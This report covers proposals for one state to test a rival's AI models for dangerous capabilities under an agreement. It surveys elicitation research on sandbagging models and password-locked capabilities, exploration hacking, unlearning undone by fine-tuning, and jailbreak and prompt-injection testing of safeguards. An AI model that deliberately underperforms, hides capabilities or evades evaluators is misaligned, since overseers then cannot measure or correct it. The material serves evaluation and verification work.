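# Testing a Rival State's AI Models for Worst-Case Capability: Access to Weights and Secret Elicitation Methods

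## What does worst-case testing between rival states involve?

Worst-case testing of an artificial intelligence model tries to find the most dangerous performance a capable and determined user could get from it. Developers already let some outside testers examine their models before release. This report covers a harder version, so far only proposed, in which one state tests a rival's models to check that the rival is keeping an agreement to limit dangerous capabilities.

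The fullest early treatment is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They suggest that states might want to evaluate each other's models to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly, or to back up a claim about a particular model. They assume that the potential cheaters are well-funded governments, which are much more capable adversaries than a regulator assumes a domestic company to be.

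The host is the state that owns or controls the model under test. The inspector is the state that wants assurance about the model, or whoever acts for that state. In a real agreement, each state would presumably be both host and inspector.

### A model that fails, and then succeeds

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and train it further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. It changes the weights, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

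In a hypothetical example, testers want to know whether a model can break into a mock company network and copy a file from a locked server. The model's makers have trained it to refuse requests for help with hacking. The testers try four set-ups, with fifty attempts at each. All the numbers in the example are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| What the testers do | What they need from the host | Successes in 50 attempts |
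|---|---|---|
| Ask the public version to carry out the attack | Ordinary queries | 0 (it refuses) |
| Ask a version that does not refuse | That version, and queries | 0 |
| Give the same version a command line, scanning software and a file for notes | That version, and queries | 1 |
| Keep the tools, and fine-tune the model on solved hacking exercises | The weights | 15 |

The zero in the first row reflects the model's refusals rather than its ability. To get past them, testers need a version with safeguards removed, which does not refuse dangerous requests. In the second row, the model tries to complete the task but can only write text, so it cannot run a command, see the result and try something else. With tools, it can, and one attempt in fifty succeeds.

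One in fifty sounds low, but a patient attacker can simply go again. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. After fine-tuning, at 30% per attempt, ten attempts are enough for 97%. (Real attempts are not quite independent, and a live target may notice the first few failures and lock the door. The sum flatters the attacker somewhat.)

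Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including prompting, providing tools, making repeated attempts and fine-tuning. Some teams are far better at it than others because they have more elicitation know-how, meaning the techniques, data and experience they have built up. Under-elicitation occurs when a test draws out less than the model can do. Scher and Thiergart list several causes. The testers may lack resources or access, or nobody may have discovered the technique that would have worked. The developer, or the model itself, may also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

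The middle column of the table matters as much as the last one. The access level is how much a tester may do with the model. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access means seeing and changing the weights themselves. The tools and the hundred attempts in the example need only black-box access, if the host provides a version that does not refuse. The fine-tuning needs access to the weights, or at least an arrangement for the host to apply the inspector's training to them.

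### Why a failed test proves little

Breaking into the network proves that a model can do it, but failing to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't, for two reasons.

One reason is sampling error. A model with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all fifty attempts about one time in thirteen, yet an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Running more attempts solves this problem. The other reason is worse, because no number of attempts at the tests in the table's first two rows would show what happens in the fourth.

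A little probability makes the point exact. Let *p* be the inspector's estimate, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let *d* be the chance that the test would find the capability if it were there. Assume that the test never finds a capability that is absent. After a failed test the estimate should fall to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If an inspector initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability, and a test with a one-in-five chance of detecting it finds nothing, the estimate falls only to 44%. If the test had a nine-in-ten chance of detecting it, the same result would lower the estimate to 9%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on *d*, the probability that the test would find the capability if the model had it. That probability depends on the testers, their methods and their access as much as on the model. Nobody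 knows *d*. An inspector can estimate it by trying the same methods on its own models, but the host may have found a better technique and kept it secret.

This is a problem for any agreement that defines its red line, the limit that the parties promise not to cross, as a capability. For example, the parties might promise not to deploy any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The imaginary model is within that limit under the first two set-ups, over it under the third, given patience, and far over it under the fourth. Its weights are the same in the second and third set-ups. A model's compliance can also change after the agreement is signed. One that passed an honest test in the spring may be in breach by the autumn because somebody has written better tools for it.

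A workable red line has to be based on what a skilled team could get the model to do with a given amount of time, computing power and access, whether those limits are stated or implied. It can't require the model to fail under every possible method, because nobody can test every method, and with enough further training almost any large model could learn almost anything. By then the testers would have built a new model instead of examining the old one. Some proposals avoid the problem by limiting the computing power used in training. That is easier to measure, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, and a state worried about cyberattacks will eventually want to know what the model can do in one.

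The size of the budget depends on which user the inspector is worried about. A domestic regulator may be worried about a criminal with an ordinary account. For a rival state, the worrying user is surely the host state itself, whose security services have the weights, a version without safeguards and the best methods their own laboratories can supply. This is the most demanding worst case, and the inspector would have to test for it from outside.

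### Three conditions, and the conflict between them

For evaluations between states Scher and Thiergart set out three conditions. In their words the evaluation must be authentic, secure and effective.

An authentic test examines the right model. A host could hide its capabilities by presenting a weaker model or an earlier version of the right one. A milder mismatch can occur without bad intent, because developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. One remedy is to compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and code and check that it is the same in testing and deployment. A fingerprint cannot reveal a second, better model that the host never declared. To detect such a model, the report suggests relying on national intelligence services, which might notice the economic or military effects of a powerful system. It warns, however, that two important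 uses, cyber operations and AI development itself, may be hard to spot.

A secure test protects the secrets of both sides. The host's main secret is the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and Thiergart mention the inspector's test questions, which a host could use to prepare its model if it saw them early. The inspector's elicitation know-how is also a secret, because a method that improves a model's performance in a test may also improve its performance afterwards.

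An effective test measures what it should. The report concentrates on the other two conditions, authenticity and security, but plainly treats effectiveness as the hardest. It describes the first two as mostly narrow technical problems and effectiveness as a long scientific endeavour. It also considers whether a host could prove that a test had drawn out enough of a model's capability even if the developer or the model were sandbagging, and suggests that such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. In 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the report found that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

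An effective test requires deep access to the model and strong elicitation methods, but security concerns give the host a reason to refuse that access and the inspector a reason to withhold its best methods. In the invented example, an inspector with black-box access reports that the model succeeds once in fifty attempts. To learn that it could succeed fifteen times in fifty, the inspector needs the host's weights and has to bring fine-tuning data that the host would like to keep. If the host withholds its weights and the inspector withholds its data, the test still produces a success rate, but the rate is too low and neither side can tell by how much.

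These interests conflict, but they could in principle be reconciled if the inspector worked on the weights in a place where they couldn't be copied and taken away. For tests that need fine-tuning, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors work in a data centre that both states trust not to leak. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes relies on a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations privately. But the states would first have to create such a data centre, and agreeing on which country it is in, whose chips it uses and who guards it may well take longer than the engineering.

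As of early December 2026, no two rival states are known to test each other's closed models (models whose weights the owner keeps private) under an agreement. The United States and China have come closest. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing how each state tests its own models is far less than letting the other state test them. Neither Bessent's remarks after the meeting, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), nor the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions mutual testing. News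 reports would not reveal a secret arrangement, but there is no sign of one.

Without an agreement, a state can still download any model whose weights a rival has published, and it can query, with safeguards in place, a closed model that the rival sells to the public. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing a model through cyber espionage to evaluate it. None of these options gives the host a say in the testing or a way to show that it has kept its word.

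The proposals for doing better fall into four families, and a real scheme would probably mix them. In the simplest, the host runs the test on its own machines while the inspector watches. The second uses a fixed protocol, a procedure that both sides agree on in full beforehand and do not change during the test. This rules out adaptive testing, in which testers choose each step based on what they have just found. The third borrows the information barrier from nuclear inspections, a combination of equipment and procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an answer in an agreed form, such as yes or no. The fourth puts the model and the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to hide code and data even from the machine's operator. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which code and data it is running.

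## How much does access to the weights change what a test finds?

Proposals for tests between states assume that inspectors who can retrain a model will find capabilities that queries alone would miss. Experiments since 2024 mostly support this, but the size of the effect varies enormously. It is large when someone has trained the model to hide or forget a capability. When a model just refuses dangerous requests, testers can find most of what retraining would reveal by querying a version with its safeguards removed. The retraining experiments used open models much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, so the pattern in their results is a better guide than the exact numbers.

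### Capabilities behind a password

When a model fails a test, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding capabilities themselves. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the lost performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. Since they knew the model's score with the password, they could measure how much performance each method failed to recover.

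The team did this with models of about seven billion weights on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn little from a one-letter answer. Training on one group of problems usually restored performance on other groups the team had locked, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject they had not locked restored much less.

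Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the performance on programming and code critiques. But it depended on the locked model already getting some answers right, and in mathematics the model was imitating such a bad mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

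Most of these models were trained to hide their abilities only in a short extra round late in training, which might make the hiding unusually easy to undo. In a toy task, small models trained to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still not many. A bigger gap is that Greenblatt and colleagues did not model a developer who deliberately defends a hidden capability against retraining, as a rival state might well do.

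*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of unlocking such models. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt, or writing the first words of its answer for it, worked fairly well, but steering its internal signals, or activations, did not.

### An auditing game

Testers in those experiments knew that there was something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the testers did not have that knowledge. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three did not sandbag, though two had distracting habits such as piling up double negatives. A second team had to work out which models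 were sandbagging.

The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours querying the five models and examining their activations, with no training allowed. It classified one model correctly. It also said it was confident that only one of the five should be deployed, and chose Cedar. The team was then allowed to train the models, with up to 80 more person-hours, and classified two of the five correctly.

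That poor score understates what training achieved. After fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of each task, Cedar performed better than it did with its password, and the team became confident that Cedar had been sandbagging. Oak was sandbagging only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The team ran out of time before training any model on these exercises. After the game, the researchers found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

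Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, by contrast, recovered nothing. A host could hand over a version that never refuses but still underperforms, and an inspector who can only query it might be unable to tell.

Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved after fine-tuning too, by around ten percentage points in a couple of cases. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it happened. An inspector who wants to know what the model can do mainly needs to remove the sandbagging, but accusing the host of cheating also requires proof, which is harder to get.

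### Knowledge that a developer has tried to delete

Instead of training a model to refuse, a developer can try to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well the forgetting lasts. They used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tried to remove biological knowledge with dangerous uses while leaving everything else intact. They then measured how much of that knowledge remained with a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 25%.

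The researchers then attacked each version in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. These were the scores for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods.

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
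|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With prompts alone, a tester would conclude that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge almost completely. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Tamper attack resistance held up much better, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently, so there was less left worth protecting. (Researchers have proposed dozens of other defences, and *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common toolkit for attacking them.)

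On the original model, prompts did slightly better than tampering. Nobody had suppressed anything, so there was nothing for the tampering to undo.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For each model, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. Against a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had no access to, it did at least as well on 60. Adding tampering results to prompt results also modestly improved predictions of the worst case from prompting, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could achieve, although the private attack beat it on five models. All 65 models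 descended from one small model, so 60 out of 65 can't be taken as a detection rate for larger ones.

### When refusals are the main obstacle

OpenAI ran a more realistic test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Unlike Cedar, gpt-oss had no hidden trigger, but it refused dangerous requests, and OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of its original training data.

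The team first used reinforcement learning to bring refusals close to zero. For biology, it then trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version remained well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A tester could get much of the same improvement without access to the weights if the host supplied a version with safeguards removed and let it use the web.

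Fine-tuning for hacking barely helped. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and its score on harder, professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not have helped, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively for that sort of work. Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

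The gpt-oss results are a useful corrective to the imaginary hacking model, which became fifteen times as successful after fine-tuning. Treating attempts as independent also overstates an attacker's chances, because some challenges were much harder for gpt-oss than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once.

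The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" danger threshold in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product before a release, but its researchers acknowledged that their results might have been limited by small training sets, fairly simple tools and a lack of examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The company had already used its best training methods on gpt-oss, so a model from a laboratory with weaker methods might have more left to gain.

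In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chemistry. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 models to stop refusing, the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry stayed about the same, so the refusals had been hiding knowledge the models already had.

Elicitation still matters for models that don't hide their capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an evaluation group, in which the choice of elicitation method made far more difference than the choice of model version on certain multi-step tasks that involve tools.

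### Whose performance does the test limit?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of testing. Two of the researchers behind the password experiments worked at Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

Human-bounding elicitation uses a team of testers to estimate the most that a human adversary could get out of a model. The estimate is good if the team is at least as capable as the adversary. In Redwood's example, a hundred full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way.

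Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do in deployment, where an unfamiliar input could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing. The model may have underperformed in testing because it was sandbagging, was averse to the task, or was imitating a human who would have done it badly.

Prompting a version with safeguards removed can be enough for the second purpose if the underperformance is widespread. An aversion to harmful tasks, for instance, will probably show up while the developer is training the model to be helpful, and that training can remove it. Sandbagging on a few carefully chosen tasks may never show up during that training, so testers need to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging, but by December 2025 Taylor and colleagues wrote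 that leading models already had many of the abilities it would require. A host can also train a model to sandbag without the model scheming. Oak, for example, had no plan and had only learned to fail at one sort of task.

Between rival states, the human adversary is the host itself. This makes the first purpose much harder to achieve, because an inspector that can show its team is stronger than a few terrorists can hardly show that it is stronger than a secret laboratory it has never visited.

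### Seeing, changing and possessing

White-box access can mean seeing a model's internals, changing its weights, or possessing a copy, and discussions tend to treat these as the same thing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface without letting testers handle the weights. The tester sends an instruction, and the developer's computers carry it out and return the results.

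Access to a model's internals can give testers grounds for suspicion. In the auditing game, the testers used probes, simple detectors trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to an honest model's double negatives, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on the readings. A reliable probe would still show only that something was wrong, and the inspector would need another method to measure the model's capability. Charnock and colleagues warn that even this access can leak secrets, because testers may be able to infer parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

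Testers with access to the weights can also change the model, sometimes without retraining it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights. Honest models got worse in a predictable way, while sandbagging models sometimes improved, apparently because the noise disrupted whatever was holding them back. Taylor and colleagues tried a variant on Cedar and Oak and found it too unreliable to separate sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a newer method for locked models that doesn't require the password. Testers compare the model's internals when it is given the opening of an answer and when it isn't, then use the comparison to choose which parts of the network to intervene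 on.

Testers who have a copy of the weights can do all of this in private, for as long as they like, and can test the same weights again when someone invents a better technique. They can also use the model for any other purpose, which is the host's main reason to refuse them a copy.

None of these experiments compared a controlled interface with a copy of the weights. But the changes that revealed the most were small, such as training on one demonstration or on 128 examples for 16 steps. A host that can build a leading model could easily do this training on the inspector's instructions. If an interface allowed it, an inspector could probably find most of what these researchers found without taking the weights away.

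The interface would have to be much less restrictive than a commercial fine-tuning service, though, because those services usually screen training data for the kind of dangerous material an inspector would bring. It would need to offer more than one kind of fine-tuning, since neither of the two attacks that Che and colleagues combined was best every time. It would have to allow training on each dangerous task, because training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Reinforcement learning would also take time and a lot of computing power. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers are not always allowed to train the models.

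Above all, without a copy of the weights, the inspector would have to trust that the host had trained the right model as requested and returned the real results. With one, the inspector could do the training itself. Having a copy therefore seems to matter more for trust, and for long or unusual research, than for the basic ability to find a hidden capability.

### Why the result is still a lower bound

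Even testers who hold the weights can report only the best performance they managed to reach. Che and colleagues note that there are far more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, so testers cannot try every prompt. They cannot try every possible change to eight billion weights either. Fine-tuning is a much better way to search than guessing, but it depends on the testers' examples and rewards, which may be poor.

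Relying on human demonstrations to draw out a model's abilities becomes a bigger problem as models overtake their testers, because the best way for a model to do a task may not be a human way. In one set of AI research tasks that Redwood Research describes, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such an agent to copy a person could limit its performance. Training with rewards doesn't require human demonstrations, but a sandbagging model could defeat it by never trying the strategies that work, which researchers call exploration hacking. Password experiments can't settle how serious this is, because they only show whether a method recovers an ability the experimenters already know about.

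The choice of tasks also limits what a test can find. Barnett and Thiergart observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that testers measure stand-ins for real attacks, and that a real attacker may find an approach the stand-in doesn't allow. Elicitation methods also improve after a test ends. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

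Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's capability by teaching it something new. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although unlocking it with its password added only 13. In noughts and crosses, training on a single winning game brought most of the models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same moves, so the models only had to repeat the game they had seen. A host accused on such evidence could fairly reply that the inspector's training had created the capability.

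Inspectors can guard against this by testing on tasks that differ from the training examples, and by giving the same training to a model they trust. A red line with a stated fine-tuning budget would remove much of the remaining dispute. A capability would then count whether the host hid it or the inspector's training produced it, as long as the model can use it on new problems.

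## What access have AI developers given government testers?

There is no public evidence that any government tester has held the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) or fine-tuned one freely. American and British testers receive versions with safeguards removed, often with inside information about how the safeguards work, but they sometimes have access for less than a week. They also have advantages that a rival state would not start with. The companies give access voluntarily, the two governments are allies, and the findings help the companies fix their products.

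### The American agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and to suggest safety improvements in return. NIST did not say how long the institute would have each model or what the institute could do with it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested o1 before OpenAI released it that December.

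The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI policy.

These agreements permit evaluation before and after release, related research, and testing in classified environments. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It said developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from other parts of the government could take part. NIST did not say how many evaluations used models with reduced or removed safeguards, how long the evaluations lasted, or whether any took place in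 a classified setting. It also did not mention weights or fine-tuning.

### A second channel, mostly secret

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a large role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the request covers only models that score above a threshold on classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside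 expert can catch a mistake.

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, lists conditions on the government's access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider risk", the danger that someone on the testing side steals or leaks something. These conditions suggest that the order's drafters expected companies to want protection even from their own government.

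CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The public therefore does not know how much access to a model the framework allows testers.

In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the administration about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. By November it had stopped, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre also had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still consults on testing methods, and in late November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating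 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its users.

For these reasons, the public would probably not have heard if a company had given American testers much deeper access in the second half of 2026, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no company did.

### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary cooperation and cannot impose decisions on companies. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, reported in 2026 that the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models. The institute had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which had shared models before deployment.

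The institute also had access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. According to CEPA, the institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation in which it warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The speed suggests that the institute mostly ran tests it already had, though it may have had the model for longer than a week.

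If the institute did that evaluation without a copy of the weights, it shows that such testing can succeed. However, depth of access matters more when a test finds nothing.

### What testers received in 2025

The fullest descriptions of access date from 2025, when both governments' testers attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. These companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and try to block the dangerous ones. The testers looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get past these defences.

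The British institute began work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what it received:

- prototypes of safeguards that the company had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with certain guardrails removed
- internal policy on biological misuse
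- the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- tests with some defences switched off, and with no risk of a ban for suspicious behaviour

The two teams met about once a week, and the institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the flaws it found. CEPA writes that all of the flaws were fixed before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI describes a range of repairs but does not claim to have fixed every flaw.

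CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the system's design, and it later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws but at first thought them useless because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a method for feeding the agent malicious instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

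Anthropic gave US and UK government testers similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, which let testers develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. The testers also saw the classifiers' scores for their attempts, so they could tell how close they were to getting through. They had documents on the safeguards' architecture and known weaknesses, and were in daily contact with the company at critical times. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the specific vulnerability.

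These accounts come from the companies themselves, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

Nearly everything on both lists concerns the defences around the model, because the testers were checking whether an attacker could get through them. The useful item for worst-case testing is the version without refusals, which Anthropic notes was also good for measuring capability. Classifier scores would be of little use to an inspector whose main worry is that the host can switch the classifiers off.

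### A scale for comparing access

"In-depth access" can mean many different things, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale in January 2026. They separate three things a developer can give an outside tester: access to the model, information about it, and time.

The information dimension covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. At the low end, a company might say only that its internal tests did not contradict the outside testers' findings, while at the high end it would hand over full reports and transcripts. The paper combines the dimensions into three access levels.

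**Level 1** is black-box access with minimal information. The tester can query the model, including versions without refusals and versions saved at different points in training, read its chain of thought, and switch the classifiers on and off. The paper describes this level as suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

**Level 2** is grey-box access with substantial information. It also gives testers the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, control over how the model chooses among them, and the ability to fine-tune the model on their own data without a filter that rejects dangerous examples. It would suit a model with a significant jump in capability.

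**Level 3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The tester can see and alter the model's internal signals and fine-tune it with a custom loss function, the formula that determines what training rewards and penalises.

Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning one level below white-box access, although many people would call any fine-tuning white-box because it changes the weights. Even the third level on their scale does not require the tester to hold a copy of the weights.

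The known arrangements fit the scale only roughly, partly because companies are often generous on one dimension and stingy on another.

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Time | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by the UK institute and Apollo Research, 2025 | Apparently queries only | Less than a week | Level 1 for the model, below it on time |
| ChatGPT Agent, tested by CAISI, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Not stated | Level 1 at most |
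| OpenAI's biological safeguards, tested by the UK institute, 2025 | Versions with guardrails removed, selected defences off, monitors' reasoning | May to August | Level 1 for the model, parts of level 2 for the safeguards |
| Anthropic's safeguards, tested by both institutes, 2025 | Unprotected to fully protected versions, classifier scores | Repeated testing over about a year | Level 1 for the model, parts of level 2 for the safeguards |
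| CAISI's 40-plus evaluations up to May 2026 | Often versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Not stated | Level 1 for the model in many cases, otherwise unknown |
| Claude Mythos, tested by the UK institute, 2026 | Not stated | Results within a week | Unknown |
| The White House framework, 2026 | Not published | Up to 30 days | Unknown |

The August 2024 memoranda are missing from the table because they set up a relationship and did not specify a depth of access.

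For worst-case testing, the important difference is between levels 1 and 2, because level 2 would allow the kind of fine-tuning that unlocked the password-locked models and the sandbagging model Cedar. Reinforcement learning would probably require something closer to level 3. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can clearly provide level 2 access today, and that existing safeguards such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements can handle the remaining security risk. That may be right for an American company and a British tester, but a non-disclosure agreement would give a company less protection if the tester were a hostile intelligence service.

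### How long testers get

Time has often been the tightest limit. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong. These limitations are some of the main causes of accidental under-elicitation.

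They found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days (four weeks) to evaluate a model. The work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted longer, but the safeguards changed during testing because the company strengthened them after each round of attacks. The American framework's 30 days would be about as long as four weeks, if companies allowed the full period.

A longer test delays the launch, and the developer may keep changing its model while the test runs. Between rival states, the host could use such changes as an innocent-sounding explanation for submitting one model and using another.

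### What the EU asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed official text on what outside evaluators should receive. Companies that sign it must give evaluators, who need not work for a government, "appropriate" access, information and time.

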